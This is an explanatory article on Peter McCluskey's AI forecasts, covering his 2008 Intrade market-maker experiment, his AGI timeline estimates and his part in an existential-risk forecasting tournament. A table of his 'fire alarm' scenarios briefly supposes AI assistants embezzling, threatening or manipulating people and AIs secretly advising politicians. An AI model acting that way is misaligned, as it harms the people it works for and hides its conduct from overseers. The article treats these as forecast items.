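# Peter McCluskey's AI timeline forecasts and prediction market record

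## Who McCluskey is, and his 2008 experiment with prediction markets

Peter McCluskey is an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, where he reviews books and comments on markets, health, politics and artificial intelligence. The blog's tagline calls him a "somewhat libertarian stock market speculator", and in a 2007 review that he tagged *prediction markets*, he described himself as someone who "trades stocks for a living". He was already writing about AI in 2006; the *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* (2026) list a post titled "AI Risks" from September of that year. He also posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and by 2008 he was a contributor to Overcoming Bias, a blog associated with the economist Robin Hanson.

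McCluskey has made numerical forecasts about AI since at least 2016. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Most often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary enough that two forecasters who name the same year may have different things in mind. Many forecasters give a median, the date they think AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after. Two people with a median of 2030 may still spread the probability differently, since one might put a tenth of it after 2100 and the other almost none.

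A common way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A single score means little, because even a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. Grading McCluskey this way would require a long list of his forecasts on settled questions, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

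### Markets and forecasting sites

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A winning contract on the exchange Intrade paid $10, so in 2008 The Wall Street Journal took a price of $9.45 for John McCain to mean a 94% chance that he would win the Republican nomination.

Intrade, based in Ireland, used real money. It closed its American customers' accounts in December 2012, after a US regulator sued it, and stopped all trading in March 2013 (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015). Manifold, where McCluskey began trading in September 2023 and has since created markets on AI, uses a play currency called mana and lets any user open a market and later decide how it pays out. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines these and later scores them. Hassoun (2026),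 in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, cautions that on both kinds of site the published probability depends on how the site produces it as well as on what people know.

McCluskey has a similar reservation about Manifold. In *Manifold Markets* (2024), he wrote that he trusted its prices less than those of the best financial markets, and that they were too close to 50%. One of his examples was a contract on whether a mining company's shares would reach $2 by the end of January 2024. Over a week in which the remaining trading days fell from nine to two, the price dropped by about 55%, to 10%. He thought it should have dropped closer to two-ninths of its starting price, or about 5%.

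His early results in election markets were mixed. He recalls losing his whole stake in the Iowa Electronic Markets, perhaps $500, by betting that George W. Bush would win in 2000. Bush became president, but McCluskey had missed the rule that the contract would be settled by the popular vote. In 2004 he lost money on John Kerry and made it back with cautious bets against Bush, such as that he would not reach 400 electoral votes. Afterwards he wrote on his blog that he felt "somewhat humbled" at having again underestimated how accurate the presidential markets were.

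### Six contracts on the consequences of an election

By 2008 McCluskey wanted prediction markets to forecast the consequences of an election as well as its winner. Hanson had proposed futarchy, a form of government that uses prediction markets to determine which policies would best serve an agreed measure of welfare. McCluskey thought a more valuable goal for the time being was a halfway version, in which voters rely heavily on market predictions when deciding how to vote. These voters would need to know what would follow from electing one side or the other. In January 2008 he announced that he would subsidize six Intrade contracts on that question.

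Four of them were conditional contracts, which paid nothing if their stated condition failed. One pair concerned the number of US troops in Iraq on 30 June 2010, with one contract for a Democratic victory in the presidential election and one for any other result. Their value ranged from 0 for no troops to 100 for 200,000 or more, with each point representing 2,000 troops. The other pair covered the increase in US government debt, from 0 for no increase to 100 for $1 trillion or more.

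That last rule makes the raw price hard to interpret. A price of 30 could mean a high expected value and a small chance of the condition, or the reverse. Dividing the contract's price by the probability of its condition, taken from the main election market, gives the implied price, which is what traders expect the contract to be worth if that side wins.

McCluskey called the remaining two contracts shock response futures. They paid if a financial price moved in the same direction as Intrade's price for a Democratic victory. Both changes were measured from the market close on the Monday before the election to the close on the Wednesday after it. One contract used oil futures for delivery in December 2011, and the other used 30-year Treasury bond futures. If the oil contract traded above 50, that would suggest a Democratic win would raise oil prices, and a price below 50 would suggest it would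 lower them. Traders don't have to do the division with this design, but McCluskey expected it to reveal only the direction of an effect, not its size.

### The market maker

Contracts like these tend to attract no trading, because nobody studies a contract that nobody else trades. To address this, McCluskey used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a rule. Hanson had devised the rule he used. McCluskey's page *Automated Market Maker for certain Intrade contracts* gives the terms. On each of the four conditional contracts, the program opened with an offer to buy 115 contracts at 48.80 and sell 115 at 51.20. Both prices moved up one step on a fixed list when someone took the entire sell offer, and down one step when someone took the entire buy offer. The gap between them stayed at about 2.5 points or less. The order size for the oil and bond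 contracts was 38. Intrade agreed to charge no fees on any of the six contracts.

The program never stops selling, but its possible loss is limited because each sale raises the price of the next contract. It can lose at most 48.80 points on a contract sold at 51.20, and only 5 on one sold at 95. Berg and Proebsting (2009) derive the formulas in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*. In the usual logarithmic version, if traders have bought a net *q* contracts that each pay 1, the price is 1/(1 + e^(−q/b)), and the sponsor's maximum loss is *b* ln 2. The sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger value makes prices steadier but increases the possible loss.

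McCluskey could have lost at most $5,193.84 on each of the oil and bond contracts and $7,906.25 on each of the other four, or about $42,000 in all. In July he expected to lose nearly $8,000 on the contracts whose condition failed and called the rest unpredictable. He did not report a final loss when he published his results.

### Early praise, and an impossible price

The first outside assessment was glowing. *Intrade’s Conditional Prediction Markets* (2008), a July post on Overcoming Bias, compared McCluskey's contracts with an unsubsidized set on the same exchange that covered growth, unemployment and crime under particular candidates. Those had enormous gaps between buying and selling prices and apparently no trades, whereas his traded fairly often. The post judged the concept "a rather spectacular success". Its prices for 28 July, when Intrade put a Democratic victory at about 67%, give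 these figures:

| | Price, Democrat wins | Implied, Democrat wins | Price, Democrat loses | Implied, Democrat loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt increase | 51.2–53.7 | 76.0–80.5 | 34.4–36.5 | 103.3–112.0 |
| Troops in Iraq | 41.3–43.8 | 61.3–65.7 | 32.1–34.3 | 96.4–105.2 |

(The post printed 105.5–109.6 for debt if the Democrat lost; the method it describes yields the wider range shown.)

McCluskey replied in the comments that he could not call this a success yet. Traders had priced one contract as if it could pay more than 100, the maximum for any contract, and he took that as a clear sign of too little trading.

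A hypothetical example shows why such a price should not last. Suppose a conditional contract trades at 12 while its condition has a 10% chance. The implied price is 12 ÷ 0.10 = 120, above the maximum payout of 100. A trader can sell the conditional contract at 12 and buy the plain contract on the condition at 10, collecting 2 points. If the condition fails, both contracts expire worthless and the trader keeps the 2 points. If it holds, the plain contract pays 100, and the trader owes at most 100 on the conditional contract. The trader therefore makes at least 2 points, and would make 42 if the condition held and the conditional contract paid 60.

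In an efficient market, people would make this trade until the gap closed. But if the exchange requires traders to cover the worst loss on each side of the trade separately, they must tie up 98 points (88 on the sale and 10 on the purchase) for a guaranteed gain of 2 points some months later. McCluskey had already noted that Intrade's margin rules gave traders little reason to correct such relative prices.

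### His verdict

Nine days after the election, McCluskey called the evidence on the four conditional contracts "clearly disappointing" in *Automated Market Maker Results* (2008). The implied price of the contract on debt under a non-Democrat had exceeded 100 about 48% of the time, and the implied price of the one on troops under a non-Democrat had done so about 22% of the time. The two Democratic contracts stayed below 100, but he didn't consider this much of a success, because their raw prices were closer to 50 and keeping them in range took less money.

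He then checked whether the implied prices moved with the parties' chances of winning. Those chances change daily for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with Iraq or the debt, so the implied prices should have been nearly independent of them. But for most periods he found that the implied prices had correlations above 0.6, and often above 0.8, with the price of a Democratic victory. Charts by the blogger Mike Linksvayer showed the implied prices for the two parties swinging in opposite directions with no news to explain it. The charts also didn't show the effect of the financial crisis, which should have raised expected debt whoever won.

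The prices in an investment blog post, *Curious Intrade Contract* (Elfenbein, 2008), make the fault easy to see. On 10 September it reported the troop contracts at 45 for a Democratic win and 34 otherwise, with the two candidates roughly level. At even odds those prices imply 90 and 68, or about 180,000 soldiers under Barack Obama and 136,000 under McCain. In July the ranking was reversed. Traders are unlikely to have changed their minds about which man would keep more troops in Iraq. The raw prices had barely moved in six weeks, while the chance of a Democratic win had fallen from two in three to about one in two. Elfenbein first read the prices correctly, as showing that McCain was readier to withdraw, but retracted this when a reader offered a mistaken explanation.

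McCluskey concluded that the four contracts had given voters no valuable information, though he judged the oil contract less harshly. Its price was almost exactly 50 in late July, but in September, when the race looked close, its price implied that oil would fall if Obama won, and McCluskey thought people should have taken that seriously. The outcome did not show whether that forecast was right, because oil futures rose over the contract's window, mostly on Tuesday morning before there was much evidence of the election result, and fell during the hours in which the result became certain. He wished he had started the window on Tuesday instead of Monday evening. The bond contract's price never moved meaningfully away from 50, which could mean that traders expected no effect or that they had too little reason to think about it.

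The 2008 experiment tested one market design in one election. It also showed that McCluskey was willing to report the failure of a project he had paid for. It does not measure his skill at forecasting AI, or much else, because he sponsored the markets and other people set the prices. The closest he came to a forecast of his own was in January 2008, when he wrote that on current trends the contracts would have enough trading "within a few weeks" to be informative. By his later account, the conditional contracts never did.

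### Why the prices failed

The subsidy itself may have kept prices wrong, since a program that offers 115 contracts at every step makes a wrong price expensive to shift. A software bug led to a test of this. McCluskey reported in *Automated Market Maker Problems* (2008) that in late October a trader found a bug in how the program handled partly filled orders and exploited it on the Democratic troop contract until the account ran out of credit and the program shut down. McCluskey cut the order size to a single contract for most of a week, then restored about half of the earlier liquidity, according to *Automated Market Maker Changes* (2008). With far less money holding them in place, prices became more volatile but showed little sign of becoming more accurate. A week is a short trial, but the result counts against the idea that the subsidy was keeping better-informed traders from correcting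 prices.

McCluskey put part of the blame on awkward pricing, which forced anyone with a standing order to revise it whenever the election odds moved. He had noticed this problem in January in the rival contracts on individual candidates. To help, he published implied prices on a web page four times a day, but Intrade would have had to change its software to let traders place orders in those terms.

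His readers added other reasons. One said that nothing on Intrade's pages showed that the contracts were subsidized. Another, who estimated having made about a third of all the trades, agreed that few people knew of the contracts or understood them. This trader had regularly been able to sell the non-Democratic contracts at or above the price of a McCain victory, the mispricing in the example above, but had come to regard an Obama win as close to certain and saw little point in pushing the price further down. The trader also kept cash free for the main election market, where a large investor was buying McCain and selling Obama in bulk. Intrade (2008) issued a statement on the unusual trading that October. Prices of related contracts are inconsistent elsewhere too. *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* documents gaps even between identical contracts on the same exchange.

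The most useful criticism was that the program ignored the main election market. A reader named Jason proposed that it track the implied price and recalculate its offers whenever the odds moved. With an implied price of 70, it would quote around 35 when the condition's probability was 50%, and around 21 when it fell to 30%. McCluskey's version would keep quoting 35 until somebody traded against it, so it paid people for carrying public information from one page of Intrade to another. The opening prices had the same flaw. The probabilities of two opposite conditions add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or lower, and a contract on that condition priced at 50 started with an implied price of 100 or more. McCluskey answered that he should have thought of Jason's adjustment, though it would have made his possible losses harder to calculate. He was less sure about a second suggestion, to begin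 with little money at risk and add more later, because early visitors might find too little money on offer to bother trading.

He returned to that trade-off in *An Improved Automated Market Maker* (2010), noting that a program which starts small gives little reward to the first traders, who may have the most research to do. *Automated Market Makers and Liquidity* (2013) drew on two years of trading in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program. In the first year, traders could earn a lot by pushing prices in an obvious direction, but in the second the market maker offered too little reward for refining prices. His proposed code offered the most liquidity near prices at which people had already traded heavily. McCluskey was glad when Manifold later adopted a market maker whose liquidity grows with trading, and said he had advocated something similar a decade earlier and then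 forgotten about it. As far as he could tell, though, Manifold still opened every market at 50%.

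## 2016 to 2021: doubts about slow AI, GPT-3, and odds for warning signs

In June 2016 McCluskey responded to Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by "ems", software emulations of individual human brains. Hanson assumed that ems would arrive first and any other kind of AGI would take a long time. In *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey saw "maybe a 15%" chance that Hanson was basically right about this timing.

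### The dispute with Hanson

Hanson based his estimate on the median answer AI researchers gave when he asked how far their subfields had come. As a made-up example, suppose the median researcher thinks that 20 years of work have covered a tenth of the distance to human ability. At that pace, the rest would take 180 years.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had complained that Hanson was passing over properly conducted surveys of experts in favor of informal ones that suited his biases. Hanson preferred the informal surveys because he wanted the experts' outside view. An outside view is based on how similar efforts have gone before, and an inside view on the details of the case. McCluskey agreed that people make large errors by neglecting the outside view. But when he went back to the forecasting advice of Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver, he found that neither recommended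 always preferring it, and neither thought that more rigorous sampling of experts would win a forecasting contest. Tetlock advised balancing the two views. McCluskey concluded that people should be glad to have both Hanson's method and the formal surveys, and should want more methods.

He also questioned Hanson's use of the median. If a subfield is a task that AI has to master, such as vision, the median makes sense, and the slowest subfields may matter even more. But a subfield can also be a strategy for building intelligence, and one successful strategy can make the others obsolete. His example was genetic algorithms, which already looked fairly obsolete next to neural networks. Hanson used subfields as people had defined them 20 years earlier, to avoid being misled by fads, but McCluskey expected many of those subfields to be dead ends. Later progress has supported this objection, since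 neural networks of broadly similar design now handle language, images and computer code, which used to be separate specialties with their own methods.

Hanson also expected AI progress to slow relative to economic growth once ems existed, partly because hardware would improve more slowly. McCluskey thought ems would speed up AI progress. He cited the economist Garett Jones's suggestion that a 40-point rise in IQ makes a country 50% more productive, and guessed that AI researchers' output depends on intelligence more than truck drivers' does. Smarter ems might therefore more than double the rate of progress. They might also run faster than human researchers, and experiments on them might show how to build other kinds of AI.

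The 15% can't be turned into a median date for AGI. It is conditional on Hanson's assumptions about ems, so it doesn't cover a world in which AGI arrives before anyone emulates a brain. McCluskey's objections suggest that he put most of the other 85% on AGI arriving earlier than Hanson thought, but he didn't say how much earlier. A forecaster could have given Hanson a 15% chance while expecting AGI in either 2035 or 2080.

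### A date from the price of hardware

Eighteen months later, in a December 2017 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, McCluskey estimated when hardware equivalent to a human brain would become affordable. He was about 60% confident that computing power would matter most to the speed of AI's takeoff. He had also moved toward Hanson's view that algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware because better hardware made the improvements possible. In 2016 he had given that claim less than even odds, but he now expected that where the two rates match, it is because researchers have enough computing power to test many algorithms.

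He started from estimates that matching a brain takes between 10^16 and 10^22 operations per second, which would cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour at 2015 prices. He guessed that organizations would wait until the price fell to somewhere between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. In the worst case, the price would have to fall tenfold four times, from $1 billion to $100,000. At 12 years for each tenfold drop, the slow end of recent trends, that would take 48 years, until 2063. With figures near the middle of his ranges (10^19 operations per second and $500,000 an hour), the hardware was already affordable.

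Developers would still have to train the system. Judging from how long young primates take to learn, McCluskey guessed that matching most of a five-year-old child's cognitive abilities would take one to three years of brain-equivalent computing. Developers might need tens to thousands of training attempts, and at first they could afford to run only a few at once. He therefore allowed 10 to 30 years between the first use of brain-equivalent computing and fully human-level AGI, which gives 2027 to 2047 if counted from 2017.

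He concluded that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would peak in the mid to late 2030s, and that his approach was mistaken if AGI hadn't arrived by 2100. He set a lower bound of about five years, because he thought AI researchers would notice if AGI were closer than that, and they didn't talk or act as if it were. He didn't state a median, but it was probably somewhat later than the peak, because his distribution ran from that lower bound to many decades past the peak.

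In the comments, a reader he addressed as Robin, apparently Hanson, doubted that a simple general learning method would be enough. McCluskey agreed that AGI would need a lot of specific knowledge, but expected machines to increasingly acquire it without human help. He cited Google's neural translation system, which had replaced software that relied more on people specifying how language works. The reader replied that a system must start with the right specifics about how to learn, and that finding those could take much longer than the learning itself. Language models have since learned translation, programming and much else from the same general training, which favors McCluskey's view, although people still had to find the training methods.

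The weakest part of the forecast was its estimate of demand for AI chips. Nvidia's sales figures suggested annual growth of anywhere from 15% to 100%, and McCluskey chose 15% as roughly his median, putting a fair amount of the recent growth down to fads. Two months later he gave an 80% interval of $14 billion to $24 billion for Nvidia's 2022 revenue. The actual figure was about $26.9 billion. He later blamed this and three other financial misses on inflation, which he had expected to stay below 10% over the five years and which reached 20%. That explains most of the Nvidia error but not all of it, since ten more points of inflation would raise his upper limit only to about $26.2 billion. (When he scored the forecast, he appears to have swapped the width of the interval and the size of the miss, which made the error look worse than it was.)

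### Five-year odds, and the question of an AI bust

The Nvidia interval came from a longer list on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2018), where McCluskey gave his own odds alongside Alexander's five-year predictions. He graded the results in *5 Year Predictions* (2023) and judged that he had done "a bit worse than Scott".

Among the AI questions, McCluskey's score suffered most on those about self-driving vehicles. He gave a 60% chance that self-driving trucks would replace at least 5% of American truck drivers by 2023, while Alexander gave 10%. He also gave a 60% chance that an average person could buy a self-driving car for under $100,000, while Alexander gave 30%. Neither happened, so McCluskey's Brier score is 0.36 on each question, while Alexander's are 0.01 and 0.09. Their odds on the other AI questions were close or identical. Both gave an 80% chance that an average person could hail a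 self-driving car in at least one American city, and a 70% chance that an AI would beat a top player at the video game StarCraft. McCluskey gave a 60% chance that AI risk would become more widely accepted as a field, and Alexander gave 50%.

McCluskey gave a 70% chance of a recession that pushed the US unemployment rate above 6%, and expected about half of those who commented on the causes to blame technology. The pandemic pushed the rate above 6% in 2020, and he admitted that he had been very wrong about the causes. His forecast would still get a good Brier score of 0.09, because the score doesn't take reasoning into account.

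By December 2019 Hanson was suggesting that the current AI boom was not very different from earlier ones. McCluskey partly agreed in *Another AI Winter?* (2019). He thought publicity aimed at the general public had peaked, along with a small bubble among companies looking into AI without a clear plan. But he expected leading companies to hold up better than weak ones, and predicted that the AI company DeepMind would grow more slowly but not decline. He gave a 40% chance that AI overall would clearly not decline over the next five years or so, a 10% chance that it clearly would, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous.

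The answer was clearly no. McCluskey had thought no was more likely than yes, but he gave a 50% chance to an unclear result. He was more confident about computing, and was willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on it in 2024 than in 2019. He would have won easily. In the same post, though, he called the recent growth in computing "obviously unsustainable" and thought this almost guaranteed that AI progress would, in some sense, be slower over the next few years. He also still described self-driving cars as close to a takeoff.

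### GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor, about six months later. McCluskey's reaction at the time is unclear. From June 2020 to the end of 2021, the *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* lists three titles that plainly concern AI or its risks: "The Precipice", "The Alignment Problem" and "AI Fire Alarm Scenarios". No dated AGI forecast by him has turned up from those months. He may have made one elsewhere, such as in a LessWrong comment, so the gap isn't evidence of whether GPT-3 changed his timeline.

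His clearest known statement about GPT-3 came two years after its release, in *QNR Prospects* (2022). The post discusses researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to store knowledge in quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), which attach learned numerical meanings to words and link them in sentence-like structures. McCluskey expected that simply scaling up GPT-3 would not produce human-level generality with a plausible amount of computing, possibly because each new version has to relearn the basics. With QNRs, new systems could build on what earlier ones had learned. He also thought that GPT-3's knowledge covered many topics but was designed for only one kind of short conversation.

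McCluskey had moved toward somewhat earlier AGI, mainly because of Drexler's proposal. He found it increasingly hard to imagine that human-level AGI wouldn't exist by 2040. But Drexler had also reminded him how far the showy results of the day were from human-level generality, and he had "maybe slightly reduced" his probability of AGI within five years. The two changes are compatible, since they would shift probability from both ends of his range to the middle.

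Nobody has cleanly tested his claim about scaling. Developers built much larger models, but they also added reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and tool use, so progress since 2022 doesn't show what a bigger GPT-3 could have done on its own.

### Thirteen ways to be warned, or not

McCluskey's *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* (December 2021) describes ways people might notice, or fail to notice, that AI was about to exceed human ability at general-purpose tasks. By a fire alarm he meant, roughly, an event that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, sounded at the time. He wrote that he had made up the probabilities and didn't "plan to defend" them.

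| Scenario | McCluskey's odds |
|---|---|
| Leading AI experts agree on the danger, and by the late 2020s no major news organization will deny it | 15% |
| Venture capitalists put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% valid alarm, 15% false alarm |
| AI companies have compute budgets of around $100 billion a year | 20% valid alarm, 10% false alarm |
| Military leaders decide that a crash program could produce human-level AI in 5 to 10 years | 8% |
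| A peaceful country starts an AI project on the scale of Apollo | 5% |
| AI overtakes people in one field after another, causing confusion about whether to be alarmed | 15% |
| Self-rewriting computer worms do major damage | 10% AI alarm, 60% damage without one |
| AI assistants embezzle, threaten or manipulate | 30% alarm, 30% publicity without a clear alarm |
| A video game character harms the business that owns the game | 8% |
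| Uploaded human minds cause alarm about AI | 8% |
| An AI becomes US president | 0.1% |
| AIs secretly advise politicians | 5% |
| GPT-7 passes a strict Turing test but can't do anything dangerous, and people conclude that AI is safe | 5% |

The scenarios can overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100%. McCluskey gave another 15% to some other kind of alarm, and 25% to getting neither an alarm nor an interesting story about what prevented one. That leaves 75% for an alarm or such a story, but he didn't split that figure between the two. He set a deadline only for the scenario about expert opinion, so it's too early to count most of the others as misses.

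He had mixed feelings about some of these alarms, and would have preferred no alarm to one that came from a military race. The scenario in which AI overtakes people field by field was based on the Wright brothers. They flew in 1903, but H. G. Wells, who knew a lot about attempts to build flying machines, still hadn't heard of their success when he predicted such machines in a 1907 book. So many earlier attempts had failed that most people were tired of checking new claims.

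### Which scenarios have come true?

A LessWrong reader went through the list in late 2024 and thought several alarms were close to going off. For venture capital, the reader cited Safe Superintelligence, a new company that had raised $1 billion with essentially no product, and Microsoft's effective takeover of Inflection, a company worth about $4 billion. McCluskey had described larger deals, with multibillion-dollar investments in new companies and occasional acquisitions for tens of billions. Investment has grown a lot since then.

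The same is true of spending on computing. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning to spend $100 billion on a data center over several years, whereas McCluskey had imagined spending that much in one year. This scenario is now among the most likely to count as having literally happened. But a large budget won't necessarily worry researchers, who may take it as a sign of danger, a bubble, or good business.

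It is hard to decide what caused the damage from a computer worm. Governments were discussing AI-assisted attacks by 2024, and hackers have since used AI models in real ones. McCluskey meant something narrower, software that rewrites itself and sometimes does more harm than its makers intended. He also guessed that people would blame the humans behind it more than the AI, so he gave a 60% chance to damage without alarm about AI and only 10% to damage with it.

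The LessWrong reader thought GPT-4 had more or less fulfilled the Turing test scenario, but McCluskey's conditions were stricter. He wanted judges chosen for their skill and rewards large enough to attract them. Alternatively, the AI could pose as a human applying for remote jobs at leading technology companies, get hired about as often as people do, and rarely keep a job for more than a few weeks. Language models have passed published Turing tests, but the conversations were short and the judges were not selected for skill. A stricter test might not settle the matter now, because the scenario also requires a model too weak to do anything dangerous.

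Expert concern comes closest to McCluskey's definition of an alarm, and it became much more visible in the spring of 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke openly about the dangers of AI, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and many leading researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The LessWrong reader thought this might be the one case in which a warning had clearly drawn a response, and otherwise found the connection between warnings and responses "pretty random". The signatures can't show that 90% of researchers were that worried, because they leave out those who declined to sign or never saw the text. In 2025, McCluskey was still giving odds on a future fire alarm.

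These ambiguities have a large effect on any score. A 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 if the judge decides the event happened and 0.04 if not, so one decision about the venture capital scenario can make the score 16 times worse. McCluskey also gave a separate 15% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the judge agrees that investors did what he described and that researchers were frightened. If the alarm was valid, his 20% forecast scores 0.64 and his 15% forecast scores about 0.02. If it was false, they score 0.04 and about 0.72. He seems to have considered an alarm valid if it came a couple of years before AGI, so nobody can tell which scores apply until AGI arrives or a few years pass without it.

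## 2022 to 2025: GPT-4 and a superhuman coder around 2029

In 2022, McCluskey took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast nuclear, biological, AI and other catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October, and Tetlock was one of the researchers behind it. About half of the participants were superforecasters, who had made accurate short-range forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. The others were mostly experts on one of the risks. McCluskey signed up as a superforecaster.

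### A tournament about catastrophe

Participants debated their forecasts in teams, wrote up their arguments, read those of other teams, and revised their numbers as they went. The organizers used a standard scoring rule for questions that would resolve by 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the longer-term forecasts, so on those questions they rewarded participants for coming close to the median forecast of people they hadn't talked to.

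The superforecasters thought AGI was a long way off. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their median probabilities that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed: 1% by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, though only five of them answered. Both groups also estimated when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile judges, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming interview problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

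Forecasts varied greatly with the wording of the question. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the chance they had given that Bostrom would announce AGI by 2050. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation, which may be a stricter standard than Bostrom's.

The two sides also disagreed about human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median expert put the probability at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the organizers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

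### McCluskey's complaints

McCluskey described his experience a year later in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he had dealt with in the tournament, and he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organizers had divided people into groups, so he saw only a small part of the tournament. But few AI experts answered some of the AI questions. An optional question about the most computing used in an AI experiment drew answers from 33 superforecasters, 2 experts in the field and 5 other experts. He suspected that such imbalances put mild peer pressure on the experts.

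Another participant, who was more skeptical about AI risk, agreed with much of this criticism but applied it to the AI-concerned people they had met. They said most of these people had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with substantial objections to their views. If both accounts are right, the tournament is weak evidence of what well-informed people would have concluded.

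McCluskey also thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have focused on when AGI would become dangerous if its goals conflicted with people's, and on how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up on AI risk alone, with 11 people who were concerned about it and 11 skeptics, which it described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

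He worried that rewarding people for matching the median encouraged groupthink and discouraged them from using evidence that was hard to put into words. But he saw one personal incentive to be accurate. If the organizers rescored the forecasts in 2050 and he came in the top 10%, he might be one of a dozen people with a good 28-year record, and somebody might think it worthwhile to revive him from cryonic suspension.

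Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten smart people believed this, and he wasn't prepared to argue against it. He had the impression that the most general AI had overtaken people in less than 1% of human cognition a decade earlier and in around 10% by 2022. He admitted he had failed to turn this impression into solid evidence.

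The discussion that most surprised McCluskey was about aliens. He had estimated a 0.01% chance that non-human causes would drive humans extinct by 2100. After somebody suggested alien invasion and the organizers confirmed that it would count, he raised his estimate to 2%, mainly because he thought some sort of alien police force might be watching from within about 10 light years and become nervous about humans colonizing other systems.

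### How the early questions turned out

By 2025 the organizers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting different dates separately. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the odds that each group had put on the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
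| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. This supports McCluskey's belief that AI was underhyped in 2022. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. An expert's smaller error on mathematics tests is therefore little reason to trust that expert's forecast about extinction.

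McCluskey didn't report his own answers to these four questions, but he did report his median forecasts for the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment, which were $300 million for 2024 and $12 billion for 2030. For 2030, the AI skeptics forecast $100 million and the AI-concerned group forecast $156 million. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, cost $191 million. If that is about right, the cost of the largest experiment exceeded both groups' 2030 forecasts about six years early. McCluskey was clearly right about the direction, but his 2024 forecast is harder to grade because companies seldom publish what they spend on training.

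### Betting on AI by 2035

Two months after the tournament, McCluskey began rearranging his investments. In *Investing for a World Transformed by AI*, posted on 30 December 2022, he wrote that AI would probably cause major changes to society over the next decade. He focused on scenarios in which AI reached roughly human level between 2030 and 2035, with effects at most ten times as dramatic as those of the industrial revolution.

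McCluskey said these scenarios were plausible enough to affect his strategy, but he wasn't confident that they were realistic, so the dates aren't a median forecast. An investor could prepare for AGI in 2032 while thinking 2045 was more likely, if the early scenario offered better opportunities.

McCluskey also saw a 50% chance, with no deadline, that one or more new companies would make DeepMind and OpenAI irrelevant. Anthropic, which was on his list of companies to watch, has since become one of the leaders, but neither DeepMind nor OpenAI is irrelevant. He expected that in about five years several AIs, with enough capital behind them, would be able to make the stock market too efficient for him to beat measurably. He thought the capital would take longer to move, and that he was unlikely to retire as a speculator before 2030.

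His favorite investments were in semiconductors, especially companies that make equipment for chip factories. He left out Nvidia because he thought its shares looked expensive and suspected that its fans were underestimating competition from more specialized chips. A reader of McCluskey's LessWrong version (2023) calculated that Nvidia's share price had risen about tenfold by November 2024.

Another reader back-tested most of the companies McCluskey had mentioned and got a return of about 36% for 2024, which the reader considered roughly equal to the S&P 500's. The test left out six stocks and weighted the rest by company size, so it doesn't measure what McCluskey earned. He had picked the right industry early but missed its biggest winner, whose growth he had also underestimated in 2018.

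### After GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Three weeks later McCluskey wrote in *Pause AI Development?* (2023) that AI research was proceeding "at a reckless pace", and that he liked the basic idea of a pause but no specific plan for one. He didn't mention GPT-4 or give a date for AGI. That August, in *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023), he discussed a world in which AI advanced at no more than five times the pace of the previous decade. He wrote that "Foom is not imminent", where "foom" means a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities. He again gave no date for AGI.

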